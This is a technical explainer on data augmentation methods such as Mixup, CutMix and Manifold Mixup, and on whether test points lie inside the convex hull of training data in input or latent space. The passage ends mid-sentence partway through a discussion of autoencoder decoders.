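# Interpolating and expanding data in latent space: when does it help models generalise beyond their training data?

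## What does it mean to extend a model's training data beyond what was observed?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on artificial examples made from real ones. In its simplest form, someone building an image classifier flips each photograph left to right, or rotates it a few degrees, and keeps the label. Other methods combine examples. Mixup averages two inputs and their labels, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Some variants instead average the vectors that a network computes from the inputs. Expansion methods push those vectors beyond the observed data.

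People usually extend a model's training data to make the model more accurate. Accuracy can improve on new inputs that resemble the training data or on inputs unlike anything in it, and a method that improves one may not improve the other.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Supervised learning starts from *n* examples, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$. The input $x_i$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and $y_i$ is the label or quantity to predict from it. A model is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters, and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far a prediction is from the truth. Ideally one would minimise the average loss over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Nobody knows that distribution, so ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples in hand:

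$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Note that $f$ enters the formula only at the *n* training inputs. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and $f$ fits every example perfectly. Then so does

$$f(x)+c\,(x-x_1)(x-x_2)\cdots(x-x_n)$$

for any constant $c$, because the extra term is zero at every training input. Everywhere else, between the examples as well as beyond them, a large enough $c$ makes the prediction arbitrarily bad. All these functions have the same empirical risk. Which of them comes out of training depends on other things: the type of network, the optimiser, the starting values.

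*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) gives memorisation as a reason to look for an alternative to empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which trains a model to minimise its average error on the training examples. A network with about as many parameters as training examples can do this by memorising them, and many networks have far more parameters. The paper cites one with a million parameters for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

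In practice the gaps between examples are often harmless. According to Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, flexible models trained by ERM do very well where the data are dense. Away from the data their flexibility is a liability, because they assume so little that their predictions there could be almost anything. AI weather models, for example, perform worse than physical models on record-breaking events. Engelke and colleagues note that regions without data contain no information, so any statistical guarantee there needs an additional assumption.

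Data augmentation adds artificial examples rather than new observations. In a region with no observed data, these examples add only an assumption about how inputs and labels relate there, which may be right or wrong.

### Spreading each example out

In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, described a general form for such assumptions. ERM in effect treats the unknown distribution as *n* isolated spikes, one on each example. Vicinal risk minimisation replaces each spike with a small distribution $P_{x_i}$ around the example, its vicinity, and minimises the average loss over all of them:

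$$R_{\text{vic}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x),y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x)$$

If the vicinity is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, sampling from it adds random noise to the inputs, and setting $\sigma=0$ gives ERM. Sampling from a vicinity of slightly shifted or rotated copies is ordinary image augmentation.

What the cloud does is easiest to see for a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ with squared error. Write $\varepsilon$ for the noise. Its mean is zero, so the cross term drops out of the average:

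$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x_i+\varepsilon)+b-y_i)^2\big]=(w\cdot x_i+b-y_i)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on steep slopes, a combination known as ridge regression. In this case, adding artificial examples is therefore equivalent to preferring flatter functions. A flatter line is flatter everywhere, so adding examples near the observed data can also change predictions far from it.

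Chapelle and colleagues tested the principle on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case. With 10 training cases, the best soft-margin support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) had an error rate of 11.1%, compared with 9.6% for a vicinal method that adapts the width of each cloud to the local density of examples. With 80 training cases, the error rates were 4.0% and 3.7%. The method helped most when data were scarce, but the test cases came from the same dataset as the training cases, so the results show better accuracy only on data similar to the training data.

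In the formula above, every artificial example inherits the label $y_i$. Zhang and colleagues objected that this requires someone to know which changes preserve the label, and that it doesn't model the relation between examples of different classes. They proposed mixup, which is also a vicinal method but places artificial examples on the lines between each example and the others, with the label changing along each line.

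### Support, hull and latent space

The support of a distribution is the region where it puts probability. A bell curve puts a little probability everywhere, so strictly nothing lies outside its support, but in practice the support can be treated as ending where the density is so low that a sample of realistic size contains nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe augmentation as a way to "enlarge the support of the training distribution", which is true of the distribution a model trains on after augmentation. But any method could enlarge that support by inventing examples, so it can't be used to judge whether a method helps beyond the observed data. From here on, "support" means the support of the distribution that produced the *observed* examples.

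The convex hull of a finite set of points is the set of all their convex combinations, which are weighted sums whose weights add up to 1 and are never negative. In the plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. An affine combination also has weights that add up to 1, but some of them may be negative.

Take the training points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), with weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Their weighted sum is the point (*b*, *c*), so the target's coordinates fix *b* and *c*, and *a* has to be 1 − *b* − *c*. For the point (0.3, 0.3) the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. None is negative, so the point is inside the hull. For (1,1) the only weights that work are −1, 1 and 1:

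$$-1\cdot(0,0)+1\cdot(1,0)+1\cdot(0,1)=(1,1)$$

So (1,1) is an affine combination of the training points but lies outside their convex hull. We can interpret this combination as starting at (1,0) and repeating the step from (0,0) to (0,1), which is why (0,0) has a negative weight.

Every point in the plane is an affine combination of these three, including (1000, 1000), so the label alone doesn't show how far out a point is. *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of how to estimate the effects of mixtures of pesticides and other exposures, measures this by the share of a move that lies outside the hull, a measure it takes from Antonelli and Zigler. The nearest hull point to (1,1) is (0.5, 0.5), so half of the move from (0,0) to (1,1) lies outside the hull. For the move from (0,0) to (1000, 1000), the share is 99.95%.

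The same geometry applies to vectors inside a network. A neural network computes its output in stages, and the numbers at an intermediate stage form a vector. The part of the network that maps an input to this vector is called an encoder, and the space of such vectors is called a latent space. A decoder maps latent vectors back to inputs. An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder, trained together so that decoding an encoded input roughly reproduces the original. An ordinary classifier's hidden layers serve as an encoder, but it has no decoder, so it can't turn latent vectors back into inputs.

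### Three senses of "beyond the data"

A point can be beyond the data because it lies outside their support, outside their convex hull in input space, or outside their convex hull in latent space. When the data are curved, a point can meet some of these conditions but not others.

Suppose every possible input lies on the upper half of a circle with radius 1 around (0,0), and the training set has five points, at angles of 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180°. If the encoder maps each input to its angle, the hull in latent space is the interval from 0° to 180°.

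| New point | Outside the support? | Outside the hull in input space? | Outside the hull in latent space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.87), on the circle at 60° | no | yes | no |
| (0, 0.5) | yes | no | no |
| (−0.71, −0.71), on the circle at 225° | yes | yes | yes |

The point at 60° is an ordinary input, but it lies outside the hull because it is beyond the straight line between its neighbours at 45° and 90°. The point (0, 0.5) is well inside the hull, since it is half of (0, 1) plus a quarter each of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but the distribution never produces anything like it. The encoder limits how informative a hull in latent space can be. Here it keeps the angle and discards the distance from the centre, so (0, 0.5) gets the same latent vector as the training point (0, 1).

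The half-circle also shows why mixing in latent space can help. The average of the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is off the curve. The average of their angles is 45°, which decodes to (0.71, 0.71), a point on the curve. This works because the encoder here straightens the curve, which a learned encoder may not do.

All three usages occur in the literature. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, define extrapolation by the support, as does *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines it by the hull of the training examples and remarks in a footnote that, surprisingly, the machine-learning literature seemed to contain no definition. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*,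 apply the hull definition to both pixels and latent vectors. They also warn of a fourth usage, in which a model is in the "interpolation regime" when its training loss is zero, regardless of where a new point lies. Whether a point counts as extrapolation can also depend on the space in which the hull is measured. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test points were inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer.

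The support is a better basis than the hull for defining extrapolation, because empty regions contain no information and a region inside the hull can be empty, as *Everything all at once* also points out. Unless qualified, "extrapolation" here means prediction outside the support.

### A test for genuine extrapolation

An augmentation method produces genuine extrapolation if the augmentation itself makes a model more accurate outside the support. The basic test is to train the same model with and without the augmentation and compare the two on points outside the support. This comparison can mislead if the test points are actually inside the support, or if something other than the artificial examples explains the gain.

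Test points chosen to be unlike the training data can still fall in regions that the training data covers. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up more than 700 tasks in which the test materials had some feature, such as a chemical element, that was absent from the training data. Most tasks turned out to be easy, even for simple models. When the researchers left out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds still fell in regions of the model's latent space that the training data covered well. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside those regions, and the predictions for them were nearly worthless. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the researchers reduced the latent space to two dimensions before measuring coverage, which can distort distances. Even so, whether compounds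 fell inside the covered regions did separate good predictions from bad ones, while the absence of an element from the training data did not.

Gains from Mixup may come from resampling rather than from the mixing itself. Some versions choose pairs by a rule, such as requiring the two examples to belong to different classes. If 77% of the examples are in one class and 23% in the other, the partners chosen by this rule have the opposite proportions, so the pairs taken together are split 50/50. This rebalancing can help on its own when the test data have a different class balance. Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, isolated this effect by keeping the selected pairs but not mixing them. On five datasets, resampling explained some or all of the improvement. On one of them, a set of bird photographs with misleading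 backgrounds, it explained the whole advantage of the best version. On another, a set of yearbook portraits, mixing within a class beat ERM even though that rule doesn't rebalance the classes, so the mixing itself helped there.

Ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models, can also explain gains credited to augmentation. On any data, the squared error of the averaged prediction is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the variance among their predictions. An augmented ensemble will therefore tend to beat a single ordinary model even if the augmentation is useless. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that ensembles of image classifiers gained accuracy on shifted data, but only as much as their accuracy on ordinary data predicted, and that a single larger model could match them. A fair comparison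 needs the same number of models, of the same size, with and without augmentation.

The hardest rival to exclude is better fit inside the support. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, but it also loses far more in the move. They evaluated 204 image classifiers and found that standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy closely. Let $\beta$ be the curve that gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's standard accuracy. They then define two quantities:

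$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}),\qquad \tau=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}^{\text{with}}-\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}^{\text{without}}$$

Effective robustness, $\rho$, is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its standard accuracy predicts. Relative robustness, $\tau$, is the gain in accuracy on shifted data from an intervention. A useful intervention has to make both positive. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to images had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 percentage points, but $\tau$ averaged −8.5 points among those of one common design. On average, the trained models were more accurate on these frames than their standard accuracy predicted, but those of the common design were less accurate than the models they were meant to improve on.

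The baseline curve $\beta$ from one benchmark may also not hold on another. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues that standard and shifted accuracy are closely linked largely because benchmarks leave out the harmful kinds of shift. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that the link can also arise from pooling very different kinds of test examples. An average gain over a mixed test set can therefore hide a group of inputs on which the augmented model is worse.

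## How often do new data points fall inside the convex hull of the training set?

In one dimension, new points nearly always fall inside the hull. If the training set is *N* numbers drawn at random from a continuous distribution, a new number from the same distribution falls outside their hull only when it is the smallest or largest of all *N* + 1. The probability of that is 2/(*N* + 1), or 2% with 99 training points. Each added dimension gives a new point more directions in which it can fall outside the hull. Images have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the chance of a new one landing inside is practically zero for any training set that anyone could collect. Balestriero and colleagues built on this to argue that current models almost always extrapolate, in the sense of handling points outside the hull of their training set.

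### How many points it would take

In one set of simulations, Balestriero and colleagues drew the training points and the new point from the same Gaussian distribution. In two dimensions, ten training points gave the new one about an even chance of landing inside the hull. In seven dimensions it took about 250. For the general case they cite a theorem that Bárány and Füredi published in 1988, about points drawn uniformly from a *d*-dimensional ball. As they state it, when *d* is large a new point is almost surely inside the hull if

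$$N>\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost surely outside if *N* is smaller. For *d* = 100 the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ points. ImageNet, the largest photograph collection in their experiments, has about a million training images.

The true requirement is far higher, as a rough calculation shows. The hull of *N* random points from a ball of radius 1 roughly fills a smaller ball of some radius *r*. To see how large *r* is, slice a cap off the big ball at distance *r* from the centre. The cap holds about $(1-r^2)^{d/2}$ of the volume. Once that share drops below 1/*N*, a typical cap contains no training point, so the hull doesn't reach into it. This gives

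$$N\approx(1-r^2)^{-d/2}$$

With $N=2^{d/2}$ points, $r^2$ is 1/2, and the inner ball contains a fraction $r^d=2^{-d/2}$ of the volume. So about one of the $N$ training points lies inside the hull of the others, while at $d=100$ a new point has only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of falling inside the hull, about one in 10¹⁵. A threshold near $2^{d/2}$ is therefore the sample size at which the first training point falls inside the hull of the rest, when most new points are still outside.

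Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out when most new points fall inside the hull. In the limit of large *d*, the hull fills a share $e^{-x}$ of the ball when $N\approx(d/2x)^{d/2}$. For half the ball, *x* = ln 2, which gives roughly 10⁹³ points when *d* = 100. Correcting the error in the published threshold therefore strengthens the case of Balestriero and colleagues.

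### Why a low intrinsic dimension does not help

Balestriero and colleagues argue that how often new images fall inside the convex hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data, rather than on the data's intrinsic dimension, which is the number of variables needed to describe them. For photographs of a face, the intrinsic dimension can be much smaller than the number of pixels, because the images change only with the pose, the light and a limited number of other things.

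Flatness matters because a hull consists of weighted averages of the training points. If the data lie on a straight line in a thousand-dimensional space, all these averages stay on the line, and the chance that a new point falls outside the hull is still 2/(*N* + 1). The half-circle from the earlier example also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but even a million training points on it leave every new point outside the hull, because no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. New points can therefore fall outside the hull more often when the data lie on a curve than when they fill the plane around it, where ten training points from a Gaussian were enough for an even chance of falling inside.

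The simulation results are consistent with this. The number of training points needed did not change when the researchers kept Gaussian data in a four-dimensional flat space and added dimensions to the surrounding space. However, it rose steeply for a one-dimensional curve that bent through more and more dimensions. The researchers call this growth exponential, but they tested only two to seven dimensions, which is too few to establish that for curves in general.

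### Pixels and embeddings

Balestriero and colleagues tested real images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They varied the number of dimensions either by cutting larger and larger patches from the centre of each image or by blurring the whole image and shrinking it to fewer and fewer pixels. With both methods and on all three datasets, the share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as dimensions were added, and it was negligible well before the number of dimensions reached that of the full image. The fall was slowest for ImageNet, whose patches lie closest to a low-dimensional flat space.

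They then turned to embeddings, another name for latent vectors. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, turns each image into 512 numbers. The researchers kept 10, 20 or 30 of these at random and counted how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

| Source of the 512 numbers | 10 kept | 20 kept | 30 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear mapping of the pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
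| ResNet-18 with random weights | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Keeping only some of the coordinates overstates how many test images fall inside the hull. A point inside the full hull is a weighted average of training points, and the same weights work for any selection of coordinates, so the point stays inside when coordinates are dropped, but a point outside can also end up inside. The 1% is therefore an upper limit for the full 512 dimensions. Training made almost no difference, and with 30 coordinates a random mapping of the pixels kept far more test images inside than the trained network did. On MNIST the trained network kept 14% inside with 30 coordinates, but that figure varied widely with the choice of coordinates.

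Two-dimensional plots can make points appear to be inside the convex hull of the others when they are outside it. Each corner of a cube is outside the hull of the other corners, in any number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues drew the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube in two dimensions with eight popular methods, including t-SNE. In the drawings, many corners appeared to be surrounded by others.

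### How far outside the test images are

A point can be outside the hull by a hair or by a mile. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured the distance. For a test image $x$ and training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the nearest point of the hull comes from solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i}\alpha_i x_i\Big\rVert^2\quad\text{with }\alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

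Every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set. In CIFAR-10, test images are on average about 1,400 units from the hull, measured across all pixel values, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. A typical test image is therefore much closer to some blend of training images than the training images are to one another. The distance from a test image to the hull ranges from 1% to 27% of the largest distance between two training images, which is 13,621 units, and averages 10% of it.

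Random data lie farther from the hull than real test images, but the difference is modest. Yousefzadeh reports distances "orders of magnitude larger" for images with shuffled pixel values, and larger still for randomly generated images. This can't be right if the distances are in the same units. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an image with random values between 0 and 255 lies about 255 × √(3072/12) = 4,080 units from uniform mid-grey. The average of 50,000 such images is inside their hull and is almost exactly mid-grey. So random images are at most about 4,080 units from the hull, which is about three times as far as real test images.

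The direction from a test image to the hull is also informative. In Yousefzadeh's examples, the smallest change that brings a test image onto the hull mostly affects the object in the picture. For one image, the nearest hull point is a blend of just 26 training images. The nearest single training image is considerably farther away and usually differs from the test image in ways mostly unrelated to the object. In earlier work with Furong Huang, Yousefzadeh reduced MNIST digits to 100 numbers each and measured how far each test digit was from the hull of each class. Those distances predicted the right label for more than 98.5% of the test digits.

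Yousefzadeh concludes that image classifiers extrapolate, but only moderately. A later paper, *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022), separates extrapolation within a model's scope from extrapolation outside it. A new photograph of a shoe is within the scope of a model trained on shoes even if it lies outside the hull, while a scan of a liver tumour is not. This is close to the distinction between inside and outside the support.

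### Interpolating along a curve

François Chollet takes the opposing view in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025). He argues that networks generalise because they interpolate, but along a curved surface, called a manifold, rather than in straight lines. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny, connected part of the space of all possible pixel values. One can morph any digit into any other through a series of images that all look like digits, or nearly so, whereas the pixel average of two digits usually isn't a digit. Training fits a smooth function that approximates the manifold, and the network handles a new digit by relating it to training digits nearby on the manifold. Chollet adds that this works only close to the training data, so the data have to cover the manifold densely.

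Balestriero and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer it with the one-dimensional curves and the embeddings described above. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a low intrinsic dimension to bring test points inside the hull, but it doesn't address Chollet's claim, which doesn't depend on the hull. A new point on the half-circle lies between its neighbours along the curve and is also outside the hull. Much of the dispute is about whether "interpolation" should mean lying between neighbours in this sense or lying inside the hull.

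If a network flattens the data manifold on the way to its output, test points should end up inside the training set's convex hull in the last layers. Yousefzadeh tested this in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that every test image was still outside the hull in the final, 64-dimensional layer. Bonnasse-Gahot replied that even in such a layer, the data may lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension. To find that surface, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder to compress the 128 numbers in a classifier's last hidden layer to 2, 4, 8 or 16 and then reconstruct them, and fed the reconstruction to the classifier's output layer. With 4 or 8 numbers, depending on the network and the images, accuracy was about the same as before, and nearly all test points were inside the hull in the compressed coordinates. With 16 numbers, about half of the test points were inside.

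By itself, the high share of new points inside the hull is weak evidence for Chollet's picture. The hull of tens of thousands of points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in eight dimensions would also contain most new points, and even with the untrained ResNet-18, about 90% of test images fell inside when only 10 of its numbers were used. The classifier needed only a few numbers, which is stronger evidence for the picture, at least for small networks that sort images into ten classes.

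### Does being outside make a case harder?

Tables of measurements often have few enough columns that some test points fall inside the hull and others outside. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) compared how well three standard classifiers performed on the two groups across 109 such datasets, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Random forests scored 0.88 inside the hull and 0.82 outside, support vector machines 0.85 and 0.76, and logistic regression 0.82 and 0.78.

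So points outside the hull were harder, but they also tend to be farther from any training point, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Bonnasse-Gahot separated them with a regression on both factors, using the 16-number coordinates in which about half the test points were inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training point was the main predictor of whether the network was right. The effect of being inside the hull was unreliable and varied across networks and datasets. Networks were likely to classify a point just outside the hull correctly if it was near training examples, and were more likely to misclassify a point in an empty region inside the hull. Barbiero and colleagues allow for such cases. They also point out that the test becomes useless once there are more dimensions than examples, because the training points then lie in a flat slice of the space that a new point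 almost surely misses.

A classifier can fail even when an image moves closer to the hull. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) examined adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Two common methods of making them moved images closer to the training set's hull in the 64-dimensional layer. The adversarial images were recognisable by their closeness to the boundary between two classes. Most ordinary test images were far from any such boundary and fairly close to the hull, while ambiguous images were near a boundary and far from the hull. Distance from the hull is therefore some indication of how unusual an image is, even when every image falls outside the hull and membership can't distinguish between them.

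For high-dimensional data, then, lying outside the hull doesn't mean a point is hard to classify. If a whole test set lies outside the hull, a classifier can still get 95% of it right with no special method for extrapolation. An augmentation method that improves accuracy on such points may only have improved the fit inside the support.

It also follows that a method can help with test points without placing any artificial examples near them. Mixup's averages all lie inside the hull, where almost no test image does, but the same parameters set the model's predictions on both sides of the hull's surface. Suppose the model is a parabola and the training examples are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every curve of the form

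$$y=ax^2+(1-a)x$$

fits both, and the prediction at *x* = 2 is 2 + 2*a*, which could be anything. Add the average of the two examples, (0.5, 0.5), and only *a* = 0 still fits. The prediction at 2 is now 2, although the new example is in the middle of the hull. That is right if the true relation is a straight line and wrong if it is *y* = *x*², where the answer is 4. A cubic, which has one more parameter, could pass through all three points and still take any value at 2. Yousefzadeh makes the same point about the boundaries between classes: a model with parameters to spare can keep its boundaries inside the hull and redraw them outside, so which version it ends up with depends on how it is trained.

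## How do Mixup, CutMix and latent-space mixing make new examples?

The extra example that determined the parabola was the average of two real ones. At every training step, Mixup randomly makes new averages like this and trains the model on them instead of the original examples.

### Mixup

Networks learn from small batches of examples, often around a hundred at a time. The method of Zhang and colleagues handles each batch in four steps:

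1. Draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
2. Shuffle a copy of the batch, so that each example $(x_i,y_i)$ gets a random partner $(x_j,y_j)$.
3. Average each pair, inputs and labels alike:

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

4. Compute the loss on the averages and adjust the network's parameters as usual.

A class label has to be a list of numbers for the third step to work, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. Suppose a three-pixel image of a cat is (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) with label (1, 0), an image of a dog is (0.6, 0, 1) with label (0, 1), and the weight is 0.7. The mixed image is (0.32, 0.56, 0.58) and its label is (0.7, 0.3). With the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, the network then has to minimise

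$$-0.7\ln p_{\text{cat}}-0.3\ln p_{\text{dog}}$$

where the *p*'s are the probabilities it gives to the two classes. The lowest possible value is 0.61, which it reaches by predicting 70% cat and 30% dog. A more confident prediction of 90% and 10% costs 0.76. On an ordinary image of a cat, by contrast, more confidence in "cat" always lowers the loss.

The parameter α controls how evenly the two examples mix. The Beta(α, α) density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$, so at α = 1 all weights are equally likely. Below 1, most weights are close to 0 or 1, and above 1 they gather around a half. As α approaches 0, Mixup turns into ERM. The larger of the two weights behaves as follows:

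| α | Average of the larger weight | Draws in which it exceeds 0.9 | Draws in which it exceeds 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 67% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 26% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 6% | 0.06% |

At α = 0.2, the second image contributes less than 1% in four draws out of ten, so the network trains mostly on images that are very nearly real. The right amount of mixing depends on the data, and too much can badly reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 to 0.4 on ImageNet, where stronger mixing made the networks underfit. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) reports an accuracy of 55.5% without mixing, 56.5% with Mixup at α = 0.2 and 44.2% at α = 2.

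Mixup's benefit depends on averaging the labels as well as the images. Zhang and colleagues compared several variants on CIFAR-10, each with the better of two settings for weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. ERM had an error rate of 5.2% and Mixup 4.2%. When they averaged the images but kept only the label of the image with the larger weight, the error rate was 5.2%, the same as ERM's. Choosing partners from an example's 200 nearest neighbours, instead of from the whole training set, gave 5.0%. Averaging three or more images at once took more computation and brought no further gain.

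*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that Mixup is equivalent to empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on altered examples with random noise added to both inputs and labels, which is why it is used against overfitting.

### CutMix

An average of two photographs looks like a double exposure. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) argued that such images are unnatural and confuse a network about which part of the picture to use. Their method pastes a rectangle from one image into the other, so every pixel comes from a real photograph. *Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation* (2018) had already tried joining parts of two images side by side or one above the other.

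CutMix uses a mask *M*, a grid the size of the image with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 everywhere else:

$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Yun and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from Beta(1, 1), so that all values are equally likely, and give the rectangle sides of

$$W\sqrt{1-\lambda}\quad\text{and}\quad H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$$

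where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the image. Its area is then a share $1-\lambda$ of the whole. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and $\lambda=0.75$, the patch measures 112 by 112, which is a quarter of the image. If the host is a cat and the patch comes from a dog, the label is 75% cat and 25% dog.

The formula leaves out one step in the published algorithm. The patch can be centred anywhere in the image, so part of it may extend past the edge. The algorithm cuts that part off and recomputes $\lambda$ from the area that remains. For example, a 112-by-112-pixel patch centred on a corner shrinks to 56 by 56, and the label changes to 93.75% cat and 6.25% dog.

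This clipping makes CutMix milder than its uniform weights suggest. If the patch's side is a fraction *s* of the image's side, clipping shortens the patch's width and height by an average of *s*²/4 of the image's side each, which leaves an expected area of $(s-s^2/4)^2$ of the image. Averaged over all the weights, the patch covers 32% of the image instead of 50%.

Labelling by area worked better than the simpler rules that Yun and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, the error rate was 16.5% without CutMix and 14.5% with CutMix and labelling by area. Giving both classes half the label regardless of area raised the error to 15.2%, and keeping only the label of the larger part raised it to 15.9%.

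Area is only a rough guide to what a picture shows. A patch cut from a photograph of a dog may contain only grass, but if it fills a quarter of the new image, the label will still be one-quarter dog. *OA-CutMix* (2026) aims to correct this bias. *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026) tiles an image with several photographs in rectangles of random size. One version treats the areas as probabilities to match, as CutMix does. The other partly avoids the bias by teaching the network only to rank the classes in order of area. On ImageNet, ranking gave the highest accuracy on all four networks in the main comparison, and matching gave the most realistic confidence levels. The versions also differed in the number of photographs per image, six for ranking and four for matching, so the kind of label may not explain the whole difference.

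### Which mixtures leave the hull

If a training set contains only two images of two pixels each, a black one at (0, 0) and a white one at (1, 1), their hull is the straight line between them. Every Mixup image is a uniform grey, (*t*, *t*), on that line. If CutMix pastes the first pixel of the white image into the black one, the result is (1, 0), which is outside the hull.

The difference arises because Mixup applies the same weight to every pixel, while CutMix gives each pixel a weight of 0 or 1, depending on its position. A larger training set could bring (1, 0) back inside the hull, for instance by containing that image. This is unlikely with thousands of pixels, judging by CIFAR-10, where every test image lies outside the hull of the 50,000 training images.

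If only completely black and completely white images ever occur, grey images are also outside the support, like the point (0, 0.5) in the half-circle example.

The hull does limit Mixup when the task is to predict a quantity. A weighted average with weights between 0 and 1 can't exceed the largest value being averaged, and this applies to labels as well as inputs. A model that estimates house prices will therefore never train on a mixed price above the highest one in the data. Producing a higher price requires a weight below 0 or above 1, which some expansion methods use.

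### Mixing inside the network

Manifold Mixup moves the averaging from the pixels to the vectors that the network computes from them. For each batch, Verma and colleagues do the following:

1. Choose a layer at random from a list of eligible ones. In one of their main networks the list consisted of the input itself and the outputs of the first and second blocks of layers.
2. Run the batch and its shuffled copy through the network as far as that layer.
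3. Average the two sets of latent vectors, and the labels, with a weight from Beta(α, α).
4. Run the averages through the rest of the network.
5. Compute the loss and use it to adjust all the layers, including those before the point of mixing.

If the input is the only eligible layer, this is ordinary Mixup. At any other layer the result differs, because the average of two latent vectors usually isn't the latent vector of the average input. For example, if a layer squares its input, inputs 1 and 3 become 1 and 9, whose average is 5. The average input is 2, which becomes 4.

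Adjusting the earlier layers matters a good deal. When Verma and colleagues blocked this adjustment, the error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.0% to 4.3%, which was worse than ordinary Mixup (3.8%) but better than no mixing (4.8%). The encoder evidently learns to produce vectors suitable for averaging.

#### Why a latent average can leave the input hull

On the half-circle, averaging the angles of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gave a point on the curve, off the straight line between them. Averaging latent vectors can do something similar for images. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues, 2018) uses black-and-white images, each showing one line running outwards from the centre at some angle. The pixel average of two such images shows both lines at half strength, but an autoencoder may decode the average of their latent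 vectors to a single line at an angle in between.

Such an image lies outside the hull of the two originals, because the new line passes through pixels that are blank in both, and every weighted average of the two leaves those pixels blank. If every pixel is strictly black or white, the new image stays outside the hull even when other images are added to the training set. Each image is then a corner of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner is inside the hull of the others.

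The decoder has to be curved for this to happen. If a decoder *g* only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, then

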